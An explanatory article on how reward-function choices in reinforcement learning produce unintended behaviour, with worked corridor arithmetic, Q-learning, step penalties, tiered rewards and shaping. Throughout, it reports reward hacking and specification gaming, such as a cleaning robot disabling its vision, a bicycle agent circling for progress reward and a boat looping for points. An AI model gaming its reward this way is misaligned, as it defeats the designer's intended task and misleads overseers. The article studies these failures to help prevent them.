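# Unintended side effects of reward functions in reinforcement learning

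## How a reward function determines what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. A rule called the reward function sets the reward, a number the agent receives after each action. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models.

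Designers choose a reward function to produce a behaviour they have in mind, but training uses only the rewards. If a different behaviour earns the most reward, the agent learns that behaviour instead. An unintended side effect, in the broad sense, is any unwanted behaviour that a reward function encourages or fails to discourage. A designer can work out several of these effects by hand before training starts, using arithmetic that needs only a few terms.

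### States, actions and return

The agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step, the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a next state. This move, called a *transition*, may be partly random. If the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action, the system is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in the field. The reward function assigns a number to each transition. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*.

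A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was good, because the action may open up or close off rewards that come later. What training tries to raise is therefore the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, determines how much weight delayed rewards get. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward delayed by a hundred steps keeps about 37% of its weight, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ it keeps less than 0.003%, so the agent learns practically as if that reward did not exist.

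The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The *Q-value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

### A corridor with a goal at the end

A corridor is about the smallest example that has all these parts. Its cells are numbered by their distance to the goal, which is cell 0, and the agent starts in cell 3. The agent can step toward the goal or away from it. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Every other step gives a reward of 0.

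An agent that goes straight to the goal takes three steps and receives 0, 0 and 10. Its return from the start is

$$0 + \gamma \cdot 0 + \gamma^2 \cdot 10 = 10\gamma^2,$$

which is 9.80 at $\gamma = 0.99$. (The exponent is 2 and not 3 because the first reward carries no discount.)

If the agent steps forward to cell 2, back to cell 3, and then walks straight to the goal, it takes five steps and earns $10\gamma^4$, or 9.61. An agent that paces between cells 2 and 3 for ever earns 0. The direct walk, which any designer would want, earns the highest return, but two wasted steps reduce that return by only 2%. With $\gamma = 1$, the direct walk and the five-step walk both earn exactly 10, and only an agent that never reaches the goal earns less.

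Q-values allow the same comparison between single actions. In cell 2, a step toward the goal has a Q-value of $10\gamma = 9.90$, while a step away, followed by the best possible behaviour, has a Q-value of $10\gamma^3 = 9.70$. The agent can choose between the two steps using these values alone.

### How the agent finds the Q-values

At the start of training the agent does not know them. Q-learning is a method for estimating the Q-values of an optimal policy from experience alone, without a map of the environment. Christopher Watkins proposed it in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave a detailed proof that it works. After every step the agent corrects one estimate:

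$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

- $s$ is the state the agent was in.
- $a$ is the action it took there.
- $Q(s,a)$ is its current estimate of what that action is worth in that state.
- $r$ is the reward it has just received.
- $s'$ is the state it has landed in.
- $a'$ stands for each action open to it in $s'$, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest estimate among them (zero if the episode is over).
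- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves toward the new evidence.

Suppose that in the corridor $\alpha = 0.5$, all estimates start at zero, and the agent happens to walk straight to the goal in each episode. The first episode changes only the estimate for the last step, forward from cell 1, which rises from 0 to 5. In the second, the estimate for stepping forward from cell 2 rises to 2.48, because the estimate in cell 1 is now above zero. The estimate in the starting cell first changes in the third episode, when it rises to 1.23. The effect of the goal reward on the estimates spreads backwards along the path the agent took.

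Watkins and Dayan proved that these estimates converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state-action pair, it tries every pair infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace (for each pair, their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). The theorem does not cover agents that use a neural network in place of the table.

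In the theorem, "optimal" means optimal for the $r$ in the update, which is the only place the designers' intentions enter the calculation. If $r$ is faulty, an agent that meets all the theorem's conditions converges on the best behaviour for the faulty $r$, and more training or a better algorithm makes it reach that behaviour more reliably.

### What the return leaves undecided

Training compares policies only by their return, so two policies with equal returns rank equally, however different they look to a person watching. Watkins and Dayan point out that a task can have more than one optimal policy even though its optimal Q-values are unique.

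If there is a vase in cell 2 of the corridor, the agent can walk straight through and knock it over, or walk round it. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10 either way. If both routes take the same time, both are worth 9.80 and the reward favours neither. The agent's choice may then depend on early luck. The route that first leads to the goal gets a positive estimate while the other stays at zero, and an agent that mostly picks the action with the highest estimate will mostly repeat that route. If the agent explores long enough for the two estimates to become equal, the choice depends on some detail of the program, such as a rule that breaks ties in favour of the first action on a list.

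If walking round the vase takes one extra step, the agent's choice of route no longer depends on chance. The careful route is worth 9.70 and the route that breaks the vase is worth 9.80, so training pushes the agent to break the vase every time for a gain of 1%. If hitting the vase slowed the agent down enough, it would learn to go round, and an observer might think it cared about vases even though its reward function doesn't include them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the source of the vase example, makes the general point that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others, and an agent might then cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

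Only comparisons between returns matter, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which multiplies every return by that number, leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, treat this as a fact already familiar from utility theory. It holds only if the designer multiplies *every* reward. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.5 for knocking over the vase, breaking it is worth 9.30 and walking round it is worth 9.70, so the agent walks round. If the designer then raises the goal reward to 100, perhaps to speed up learning, but leaves the penalty alone, breaking the vase is worth 97.5 and walking round it is worth 97.0, so the agent breaks it. If the designer had also raised the penalty tenfold, the agent would still walk round.

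According to a theorem restated in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, for a fixed environment and discount factor, if and only if they differ by some combination of three changes: multiplication by a positive number, a particular kind of added reward known as potential shaping, and a redistribution of reward among the possible next states that keeps the average for each action the same. Any other change alters the comparison between at least some policies, though not necessarily at the top of the ranking. For example, adding the same number to every reward generally changes the ranking in tasks like the corridor, where the agent's behaviour determines how many rewards it collects before the episode ends.

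### True reward and proxy reward

Calling a behaviour unwanted means judging it by a standard other than the reward that produced it. Researchers express that standard as a second reward function, the *true reward*, which scores behaviour as the designer would want it scored. The agent trains on the *proxy reward*. In the theoretical paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes and is unknown to the agent, which optimises a proxy because the true reward is "too complex to codify exactly". (Rewards in that paper attach to final outcomes rather than single steps, but the distinction applies in both cases.) The proxy may be a handwritten formula or a neural network fitted to people's choices between alternatives, as is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback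 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly assumes that a person specifies a proxy and that the ground-truth reward is unobservable.

The true reward is hard to study because its distance from a proxy can't be measured if nobody can write the true reward down. Experimenters get around this by building small simulated environments in which they write both functions. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this with a cleaning task on a grid, where the gap between proxy and true reward is deliberate and the effect of a remedy on that gap can be measured exactly. Such results are precise about the gap the experimenter built in, but they are weaker evidence about unplanned gaps.

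A proxy can also differ from the true reward because the true reward comes too rarely for an agent to learn from it in practice. A *sparse* reward comes only at a rare event, such as reaching the goal in the corridor. If the corridor were a thousand cells long, an agent that began by moving at random would seldom reach the end, and it would have nothing to learn from until it did. A *dense* reward gives a signal at most steps, such as a small bonus for each step toward the goal. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* describes such signals as often necessary for an agent to discover a sparse or delayed objective within a practical training budget.

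*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two reward schemes for an agent that has to reach a target orientation. Both give a reward of 100 on arrival. One also rewards each step according to the direction and size of the move, while the other subtracts 1 for every step. The paper calls the second scheme sparse, although a penalty at every step is not sparse in the strict sense. Over five training runs, the agent with the fixed penalty learned more slowly but reached the same performance by the end. The extra guidance therefore only sped up learning on this task. This matters because every reward added for guidance is one more that an agent can collect without doing the task.

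### The unwanted outcomes

Amodei and colleagues distinguished two ways that a wrong objective can cause accidents in machine learning, and the field still uses their distinction. *Negative side effects* occur when the objective covers the task but leaves out the rest of the environment. *Reward hacking* occurs when the objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but defeats its purpose. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. If it knocks over a vase because that makes the cleaning faster, that is a side effect. The office still gets cleaned, and the repair is to add the missing term to the reward function. If the robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none, that is reward hacking. The office stays dirty, and the repair is to correct a term that measures the wrong thing. They note that both faults lead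 to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data.

A finer division into four outcomes is useful for reward functions because each outcome is caused by a different feature of the reward. An agent may fall into a loop, repeating a sequence of states that earns more reward than finishing the task, as an agent in a boat-race game did when it circled for points. It may show action oscillation, in which control outputs such as motor commands switch rapidly from one time step to the next. It may exploit a flawed proxy, raising the score in ways that fail the intended task. The 2016 paper called this reward hacking, and later papers defined it formally. Finally, the agent may cause environmental side effects, which are changes to its surroundings that the task did not require and the reward does not count. These categories can overlap. For example, a loop that collects points also exploits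 a proxy.

People use the word "oscillation" for three different things. It can mean looping behaviour, where the agent moves back and forth between states, like the one pacing between cells 2 and 3. It can mean rapid switching of control signals, which may happen even while a robot makes steady progress to its goal. Or it can mean unstable performance during training, where the agent's average return rises and falls. The first two are behaviours of a trained agent and can be side effects of its reward function. The third describes the learning process, and an agent whose return varies widely during training may still learn a policy that neither loops nor jitters.

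## Goal rewards, step rewards and the speed of learning

In the three-cell corridor, an agent that moves at random soon reaches the goal. In other environments, this can take far longer. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away and every cell offers two actions, one step forward or a return to the start. If only the goal gives a reward, the agent chooses at random until it happens to move forward 20 times in a row. That takes about 2.1 million actions on average, and each extra cell doubles the number.

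Until the agent first reaches the goal, each update replaces a 0 with a 0, because the rewards and the starting Q-values are all 0. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, points out that the agent keeps no record of which actions it has already tried, and that an agent with a fixed rule for breaking ties could cycle forever. Replaying stored experience doesn't help either, because the stored rewards are also all 0.

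### A penalty for every action

Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, showed that a very small change to the reward function removes this problem. They compared two reward functions for the same task. The *goal-reward representation* gives 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else. The *action-penalty representation* gives −1 for every action and no extra reward at the goal, where the penalties stop. Both make the shortest path the best policy, although the goal reward does so only with a discount factor below 1.

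When Q-learning starts with all Q-values at zero, the number of actions it takes to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states $n$ under the goal reward, but grows no faster than $n^3$ under the action penalty.

In the corridor, for example, suppose the learning rate is 1 and the agent's first move from cell 3 is away from the goal. The estimate for that action drops from 0 to −1, while the estimate for stepping forward is still 0, so the agent steps forward the next time it is in cell 3. Untried actions always look better than tried ones, so the agent explores the environment in a fairly orderly way.

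A designer can get the same effect by keeping the goal reward and starting all estimates at 1. Each early use of an action then multiplies its estimate by $\gamma$, which again makes tried actions look worse than untried ones. Koenig proved that until this agent reaches the goal, it makes the same moves as one trained on the action penalty, provided both break ties the same way. The cubic bound therefore holds for this agent too.

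The bound is tight. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons constructed a line of states in which one action leads forward and the others lead back to earlier states. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first, so any algorithm that starts without knowledge of the environment can need $(n^3 - n)/6$ actions to reach the end, or 1,330 for 20 states. An agent that builds a map as it goes can do better in some other environments.

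These results rest on strong assumptions. Each action always has the same outcome, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent always knows which state it is in. The count also stops at the first visit to the goal, so the bound covers finding the goal and not learning the shortest path to it. Koenig left the case of random outcomes open. One difficulty is that a run of bad luck can push an estimate below its true value, after which an agent that always picks the highest estimate may never try that action again. (Kearns and Singh found a polynomial bound for a class of random environments in 1998, according to *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online list of such results.)

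### When the goal is worth reaching

The action penalty works partly because it is negative. A positive reward for each step can make the agent avoid the goal altogether, and there is an exact threshold for this. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values* (2006), considered a reward function with two values: $r$ for every ordinary step, and $r_g$ for entering the goal, which ends the episode. An agent that never enters the goal collects $r$ for ever, which is worth

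$$Q_\infty = r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that enters the goal on its $d$-th step collects $r$ for $d-1$ steps and then $r_g$. Its return is

$$\frac{r\,(1-\gamma^{d-1})}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{d-1} r_g \;=\; Q_\infty + \gamma^{d-1}\,(r_g - Q_\infty).$$

If $r_g$ is greater than $Q_\infty$, the bracket is positive, so reaching the goal is better than wandering, and reaching it sooner is better still. If $r_g$ is less than $Q_\infty$, entering the goal loses reward, so the best policy is never to enter it. Matignon and colleagues describe the best policy in that case as random everywhere except for a local repulsion around the goal. They call $Q_\infty$ the value far from the goal because the last term approaches zero as $d$ grows.

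In the corridor, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the goal pays 10. Suppose the starting cell also has a side exit, one step away, that ends the episode with a reward of −5. The step reward alone then decides which of three behaviours is best:

| Reward per ordinary step | Walk to the goal | Wander for ever | Take the exit | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 11.79 | 100 | −5 | wander |
| 0 | 9.80 | 0 | −5 | walk to the goal |
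| −1 | 7.81 | −100 | −5 | walk to the goal |
| −10 | −10.10 | −1,000 | −5 | take the exit |

With +1 per step, wandering is worth 100 and the goal only 10, so a fully trained agent stays out of the goal. This is the simplest kind of positive reward cycle. With −10 per step, even the direct walk has a total return of −10.1, so the agent takes a penalty of 5 to leave at once. Walking to the goal is the best policy only if the step reward lies between about −7.4 and 0.1.

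The lower limit depends on the layout. A penalty of −1 is harmless when the goal is three steps away, but if the agent starts 16 steps away, walking to the goal is worth −5.39, which is less than taking the exit. A designer who tests the penalty in a small version of the task could easily miss this.

When the agent can end the episode, adding a constant to every reward encourages it to prolong the episode if the constant is positive, or to end it sooner if the constant is negative. In a task that never ends, adding $c$ to the reward at every step adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy's return, which does not change their ranking. The ranking also stays the same in a task that always lasts the same number of steps, though the amount added to each return is different.

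An exact correction for tasks that the agent can end is to add the value of the missed future step rewards to each terminal reward. If each ordinary step in the corridor earns an extra +1, the goal reward must be 110 and the exit reward 95. Walking to the goal, wandering and exiting are then worth 109.80, 100 and 95, each exactly 100 more than before.

Step penalties have another weakness in environments with traps. In *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, Koenig and Liu (2002) studied robots near hazards such as staircases, for which reaching the goal matters more than reaching it quickly. They showed that a step penalty without discounting guarantees that the best plan reaches the goal, if any plan can. With discounting, neither a step penalty nor a goal reward guarantees this.

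Suppose a robot can take a safe route of 50 steps or a route of 3 steps with a 20% chance of falling down the stairs and never getting out. With −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the safe route is worth −39.5. A fall is worth −100 in total, however long the robot lies there, so the short route is worth −22.4 on average and the robot takes it. With a discounted reward of 10 for reaching the goal instead, the robot also takes the short route, which is worth 7.84 against 6.11 for the safe one. Without discounting, the step rewards after a fall add up to −∞, so the robot takes the safe route. The discount factor alone can therefore cause this side effect, even when the reward function looks reasonable.

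### Initial estimates and early behaviour

$Q_\infty$ also governs how the agent behaves at the start of training. Suppose all estimates begin at the same value $Q_i$, and the agent takes an ordinary step into a state it has not visited before. The Q-learning update gives

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma Q_i - Q_i\,].$$

Since $r = (1-\gamma)\,Q_\infty$, this becomes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha(1-\gamma)(Q_\infty - Q_i).$$

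The first update moves the estimate toward $Q_\infty$, and the direction of that move decides what the agent does next. Matignon and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **$Q_i > Q_\infty$.** The estimate falls, so the agent favours actions it has not tried. They call this systematic exploration.
- **$Q_i = Q_\infty$.** The estimate does not change, so the agent moves at random until it finds the goal.
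- **$Q_i < Q_\infty$.** The estimate rises, so the agent favours what it has already done. They call this "moving round in circles".

Both of Koenig and Simmons's remedies are cases of systematic exploration. With the action penalty, $Q_i$ is 0 and $Q_\infty$ is −100 (at $\gamma = 0.99$). With the goal reward and initial estimates of 1, $Q_i$ is 1 and $Q_\infty$ is 0. The exponential search happens when both values are 0.

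Many programs start estimates at 0 by default, which causes problems when the step reward is positive. An agent that gets +1 per step starts in the circling regime. If the goal reward is less than 100, the best policy also avoids the goal. If the goal reward is 200, the best policy is to walk straight to the goal, but the agent still circles at first. An observer who watched only the first hours of training couldn't tell these two cases apart.

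Matignon and colleagues tested the three regimes in a maze of 20 by 20 cells, with a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere, and a discount factor of 0.9. Moves went in the intended direction 60% of the time, and the agent took a random action on one step in ten. Averaged over 50 runs, agents whose estimates started above 0 found the goal faster in the first trials than agents whose estimates started at 0. But in later trials they needed more steps because they kept exploring, and higher starting estimates made them explore more.

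There are no curves for starting values below 0, because those agents took too long to reach the goal. In a companion paper, *Improving Reinforcement Learning Speed for Robot Control*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat explain that the robot circled in one area while its estimates there rose slowly toward zero. They say this would break down at around $-1.7 \times 10^{-308}$, near the limits of the computer's number format.

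### Rewards that rise toward the goal

A step penalty makes the agent explore but doesn't indicate where the goal is. In the same maze, Matignon and colleagues also considered a penalty equal to the squared distance to the goal, counted in cells and ignoring walls. They report that it led to "unlearning", with the agent getting worse after a few good trials. Some dead ends are close to the goal but on the other side of a wall, so the penalty there is small. Early in training, the agent explores enough to back out of them. Later, it gets out only if it happens to take several random actions in a row, because the actions that lead out have lower estimates.

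They treat this as a failure of exploration and assume that the best policy is still the shortest path. In some layouts, the reward function itself causes the problem. Suppose a dead end is 2 cells from the goal in a straight line, and the way out takes the agent back to a distance of 6 before turning toward the goal, a detour of 10 moves. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in the dead end brings a penalty of 4 per step, or 40 in total, while the detour brings a total penalty of about 103. The best policy for this reward is therefore to stay put, and no amount of exploration would change that. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the total penalty is 400 for staying and 137 for the detour, so the agent would leave.

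As a safer alternative, Matignon and colleagues proposed a bell-shaped reward around the goal,

$$r = \beta\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the new state to the goal, $\beta$ sets the height of the bell and $\sigma$ its width. Far from the goal the reward is practically flat, so dead ends out there no longer attract the agent. With $\beta = 10$ and $\sigma = 3.5$, the bell was wide enough to take in a few dead ends, and unlearning set in after about 80 trials. With $\sigma = 2$, it reached only about 6 steps from the goal, there was no unlearning, and learning was faster.

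The narrow bell isn't safe in every program, though. An agent that paces between cells one and two steps from the goal collects between 6 and 9 at every step, which is worth about 74 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10. If nothing follows the goal, as in the corridor, the agent should never enter it. The maze agents did enter it, probably because all table entries started at 100, including those for the goal state. Trials end there, so the update rule never changes those entries. Entering the goal was therefore worth $10 + 0.9 \times 100 = 100$, as if the agent went on collecting 10 per step forever. A programmer who copied the reward function but set the value of the goal state to zero, as is standard, would get an agent that keeps pacing near the goal.

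Matignon and colleagues preferred to leave the rewards alone and put the information about distance into the initial estimates. They call this a *goal bias*. In the maze, they went back to a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and started each estimate at a small positive number (at most 0.001) that was largest near the goal. Agents with this bias learned much faster than agents whose estimates started at 0. Like the distance penalty, the bias was wrong about the dead ends, but it did no lasting harm.

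Training overwrites initial estimates, but the agent receives a step's reward every time it takes that step. Under the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem, Q-learning converges to the same values wherever it starts, so biasing the initial values toward the goal can change only how learning proceeds. The same is true of optimistic initial values and of potential-based shaping, which is equivalent to a choice of initial Q-values. Step rewards, distance penalties and bell-shaped rewards are part of the return that the agent maximizes, so they can change which policy is best.

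Initial estimates can matter in practice even if they affect only the path that learning takes. Real training runs stop after a finite time, and an agent that has spent the whole run circling will keep circling when its designers deploy it. Initial estimates may also decide between policies with equal returns, such as two equally long routes past the vase. But more training fixes the circling, while it can't fix an agent that avoids the goal because the reward for each step is too high.

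The pendulum experiment by Matignon and colleagues fits this distinction. The agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, and keep it there. They compared six combinations of rewards and starting estimates over 10,000 trials, with 10 runs each, and counted the trials before the first success:

- **Reward 1 near upright, 0 elsewhere, estimates from 0:** very hard to learn, because the agent moved at random while the pendulum hung down.
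- **The same reward, estimates from 0.1:** better.
- **The same reward with a goal bias:** no obvious further gain.
- **Reward equal to the height of the tip, estimates from 0:** disappointing. This reward is positive in the upper half of the swing, where the agent repeated itself, and negative in the lower half, where it explored.
- **Bell-shaped reward around upright, estimates from 10:** about as good as the 0-or-1 reward with systematic exploration.
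- **Bell-shaped reward with a goal bias:** the best of the six.

By the end, all six kept the pendulum up for about 14 of the 20 seconds in a trial. In this task, the choice of reward affected how fast the agent learned but had little effect on its final performance. However, every trial lasted 20 seconds, so the agent could gain nothing by ending a trial early or prolonging it. The experiment therefore can't show the side effects that come from episodes of variable length.

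### Choosing rewards for speed without changing the policy

A dense reward can speed up learning but can also change the best policy. One way to avoid this is to choose the policy first, then search for the reward function that lets an agent learn it fastest. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, did this on small problems, beginning with a textbook grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava. They drew about 10 million reward functions at random, with a separate value for each state. The intended policy was the best policy under only 5,000 of them, or 0.05%. An agent would eventually learn the same behaviour from any of those 5,000, but over 10,000 steps of Q-learning they differed greatly in how often the agent's preferred action was the intended one.

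Two properties of a reward function helped explain the differences. One is the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. In cell 2 of the corridor, the gap is only 0.20 (9.90 against 9.70), so a small error in the estimates can reverse the agent's choice. With a penalty of 1 per ordinary step, the gap grows to 2.17, which is another reason step penalties help.

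Sowerby and colleagues call the other property the *subjective discount*. It is the lowest value to which one can reduce the discount factor $\gamma$ before the intended policy stops being the best. If it is low, the agent can find the right action by looking only a few steps ahead.

They then wrote a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to choose rewards for a given intended policy. It picks rewards between −1 and 1 that make the intended action beat every alternative in every state by as wide a margin as possible, both at the real discount factor and at a chosen lower, "subjective" one. On the lava grid, it changed the textbook step reward from −0.04 to −0.0223 and the goal reward from +1 to +0.6119, and left the lava reward at −1. The agent's preferred action then matched the intended policy on 88,364 of 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 under the textbook rewards.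 Agents learned fastest at an intermediate subjective discount factor, rather than the lowest possible one.

The results were clearer in a chain of 60 states. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the action gap was 0.0024 with a goal reward and 0.0485 with an action penalty, and the agent with the penalty learned much faster, as Koenig and Simmons's theory predicts. Sowerby and colleagues then added subgoals at every third state. They had to search for a constant subgoal reward that preserved the intended policy, and found one at −0.7, slightly higher than the −1 for an ordinary step. This constant reward made learning slower than it was without subgoals, while subgoal rewards that increased toward the goal made it faster.

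They also tried giving every state its own reward. The version from the linear program worked well, and all its intermediate rewards were negative, which stops the agent from preferring them to the goal. Another fully dense reward, which also led to the right policy but had an action gap near zero, did much worse. A badly designed dense reward can therefore slow learning as well as risk side effects, contrary to the common assumption that dense rewards at least make learning faster.

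The method gives a strong guarantee because its constraints rule out any reward function that would teach anything other than the intended behavior. However, the designer has to know the intended action in every state and the probability of every transition. A designer who knows all that hardly needs reinforcement learning, except to study how rewards affect it.

### Tiered rewards

Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward* (2024), looked for a guarantee that requires less knowledge. The designer only sorts states into tiers from bad to good. With three tiers (obstacles, ordinary background states and goals, where obstacles and goals end the task), the rewards have to satisfy

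$$r_{\text{obstacle}} \;<\; \frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma} \;<\; r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The middle term is $Q_\infty$. The right-hand inequality is the threshold from Matignon and colleagues, and the left-hand one adds that hitting an obstacle must be worse than wandering forever. In the corridor with the side exit, the condition is $-5 < 100r < 10$, so the step reward must be between −0.05 and 0.1. A penalty of −1 violates this condition, although it works when the goal is three steps away. The stricter limit holds for a corridor of any length, so the designer doesn't need to know its length.

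The condition guarantees a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning one that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with a strict advantage somewhere. This standard excludes only policies that are plainly worse, so a Pareto-optimal policy may still accept a higher risk of an accident for a higher chance of success. Intuitive reward functions often fail to meet it. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions for the lava grid that rewarded lava less than background and background less than the goal, as most people would. Of these, 90.5% led to dominated policies.

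With more than three tiers, the rewards must all be zero or negative, and the reward of each tier must be less than $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the reward of the tier above. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty in each tier is more than 100 times the penalty in the tier above. With these rewards, the agent climbs to better tiers as fast as it can and avoids falling back.

Agents trained this way also learned quickly. In a grid where the agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal, tiered rewards led to faster learning than a plain step penalty or a shaping reward built from the same tiers. When the estimates started at 0, the shaping reward did far worse than the plain penalty. It was positive for moves within a tier, so a starting value of 0 was no longer optimistic, the problem Matignon and colleagues had described in 2006. The shaping reward did better when all estimates started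 at 100,000, but still not as well as tiered rewards.

Tiered rewards also led to the fastest learning of the three in three small navigation tasks where a neural network learned from images, although results varied widely between runs in one of them, a set of four connected rooms. Using more than five tiers slowed learning in that task. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to numerical precision, because they had scaled the rewards to between −1 and 0, which put the better tiers so close to 0 that the network could hardly distinguish them.

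The guarantee depends on how the designer sorts states into tiers. Sorting them by straight-line distance to the goal can bring back the dead-end problem in a worse form. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and tiers that pay 0, −0.1, −1.1 and −11.1, and put a dead end in the tier that pays −1.1. Staying there for ever gives a return of −11. If the only way out leads through the tier below, the first step alone brings a reward of −11.1, so the agent stays in the dead end however close the goal is. In doing so, it follows the tiers exactly as the theorem guarantees. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of distance for the four rooms and their agents still learned the task, so the problem arises only in unfavourable layouts.

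## Rewards for progress and loops that never reach the goal

When an agent would take too long to find the goal by chance, designers often reward it for getting closer. If moving away isn't penalized, the agent can collect this reward repeatedly by stepping forward and back. This is a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of states that ends where it began and leaves the agent with a net gain in reward.

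### Pacing in the corridor

Suppose that in the three-cell corridor each step toward the goal earns 1, each step away earns 0, and entering the goal still adds 10. An agent that paces between cells 3 and 2 collects 1 on every second step, which is worth

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

An agent that walks straight to the goal earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2(1 + 10)$. Which of the two is better depends on the discount factor:

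| Discount factor | Walk to the goal | Pace, if stepping back is free | Pace, if stepping back costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 12.8 | 50.3 | 0.50 |

The reward function produces the intended behaviour at $\gamma = 0.9$, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it makes endless pacing worth about four times as much as reaching the goal. Pacing becomes the more valuable option at about $\gamma = 0.956$. Designers usually raise the discount factor to make an agent more far-sighted, but in this case raising it past that point keeps the agent from ever reaching the goal.

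At 0.99, the agent's best policy is to walk to cell 1 and then pace between cells 1 and 2. This earns slightly more (50.7) than pacing at the start because the agent collects the reward for the second forward step sooner. An observer would see the agent repeatedly stop one step short of the goal and turn back. It would look as if it had nearly learned the task, even though it had already found the best policy for its reward.

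A large enough goal reward can outweigh the loop, but how large depends on the discount factor. In the corridor it must exceed about 49 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 499 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Without discounting, no finite goal reward is enough if the agent can continue forever. Toryn Klassen used a case like this in a 2016 lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every step gives a reward of −1, a step in the right direction earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one back bring a net gain of 1, so after 200 steps the agent has matched the goal reward and can keep looping. To prevent the loop, the step penalty would have to exceed half the progress bonus, because each lap incurs the penalty twice and earns the bonus once.

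The same sum works for longer loops. If one lap takes $k$ steps and earns a discounted reward of $C$, repeating it forever is worth $C/(1-\gamma^k)$. A positive reward cycle is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the agent will loop, because reaching the goal may be worth more. In the corridor, the cycle exists at both discount factors, but repeating it is worth more than reaching the goal only at the higher one.

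The circling that Matignon and colleagues described can also trap an agent in a loop even when leaving it would earn a higher return. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent whose estimates start at 0 may by chance step back the first time it reaches cell 2. If it never explores, it will keep stepping back, for a return of about 4.7, and never learn that stepping forward is worth 10.9. Enough random actions will end this loop, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ they only help the agent find the better loop.

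### A bicycle, a soccer player and a boat

The classic case is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Balancing alone had gone well with a very simple reward. Randløv (1998) explains in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), that the agent's only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. It fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance, and the researchers stopped training once it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

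The problem arose when the bicycle had to drive to a goal. In a passage that Klassen's lecture quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm write that they first rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far away, each lap brings the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer, which earns reward, and then takes it the same distance back, which is not penalized. The loop in the corridor example works the same way. The abstract reports that they did solve the combined task of balancing and driving to a goal.

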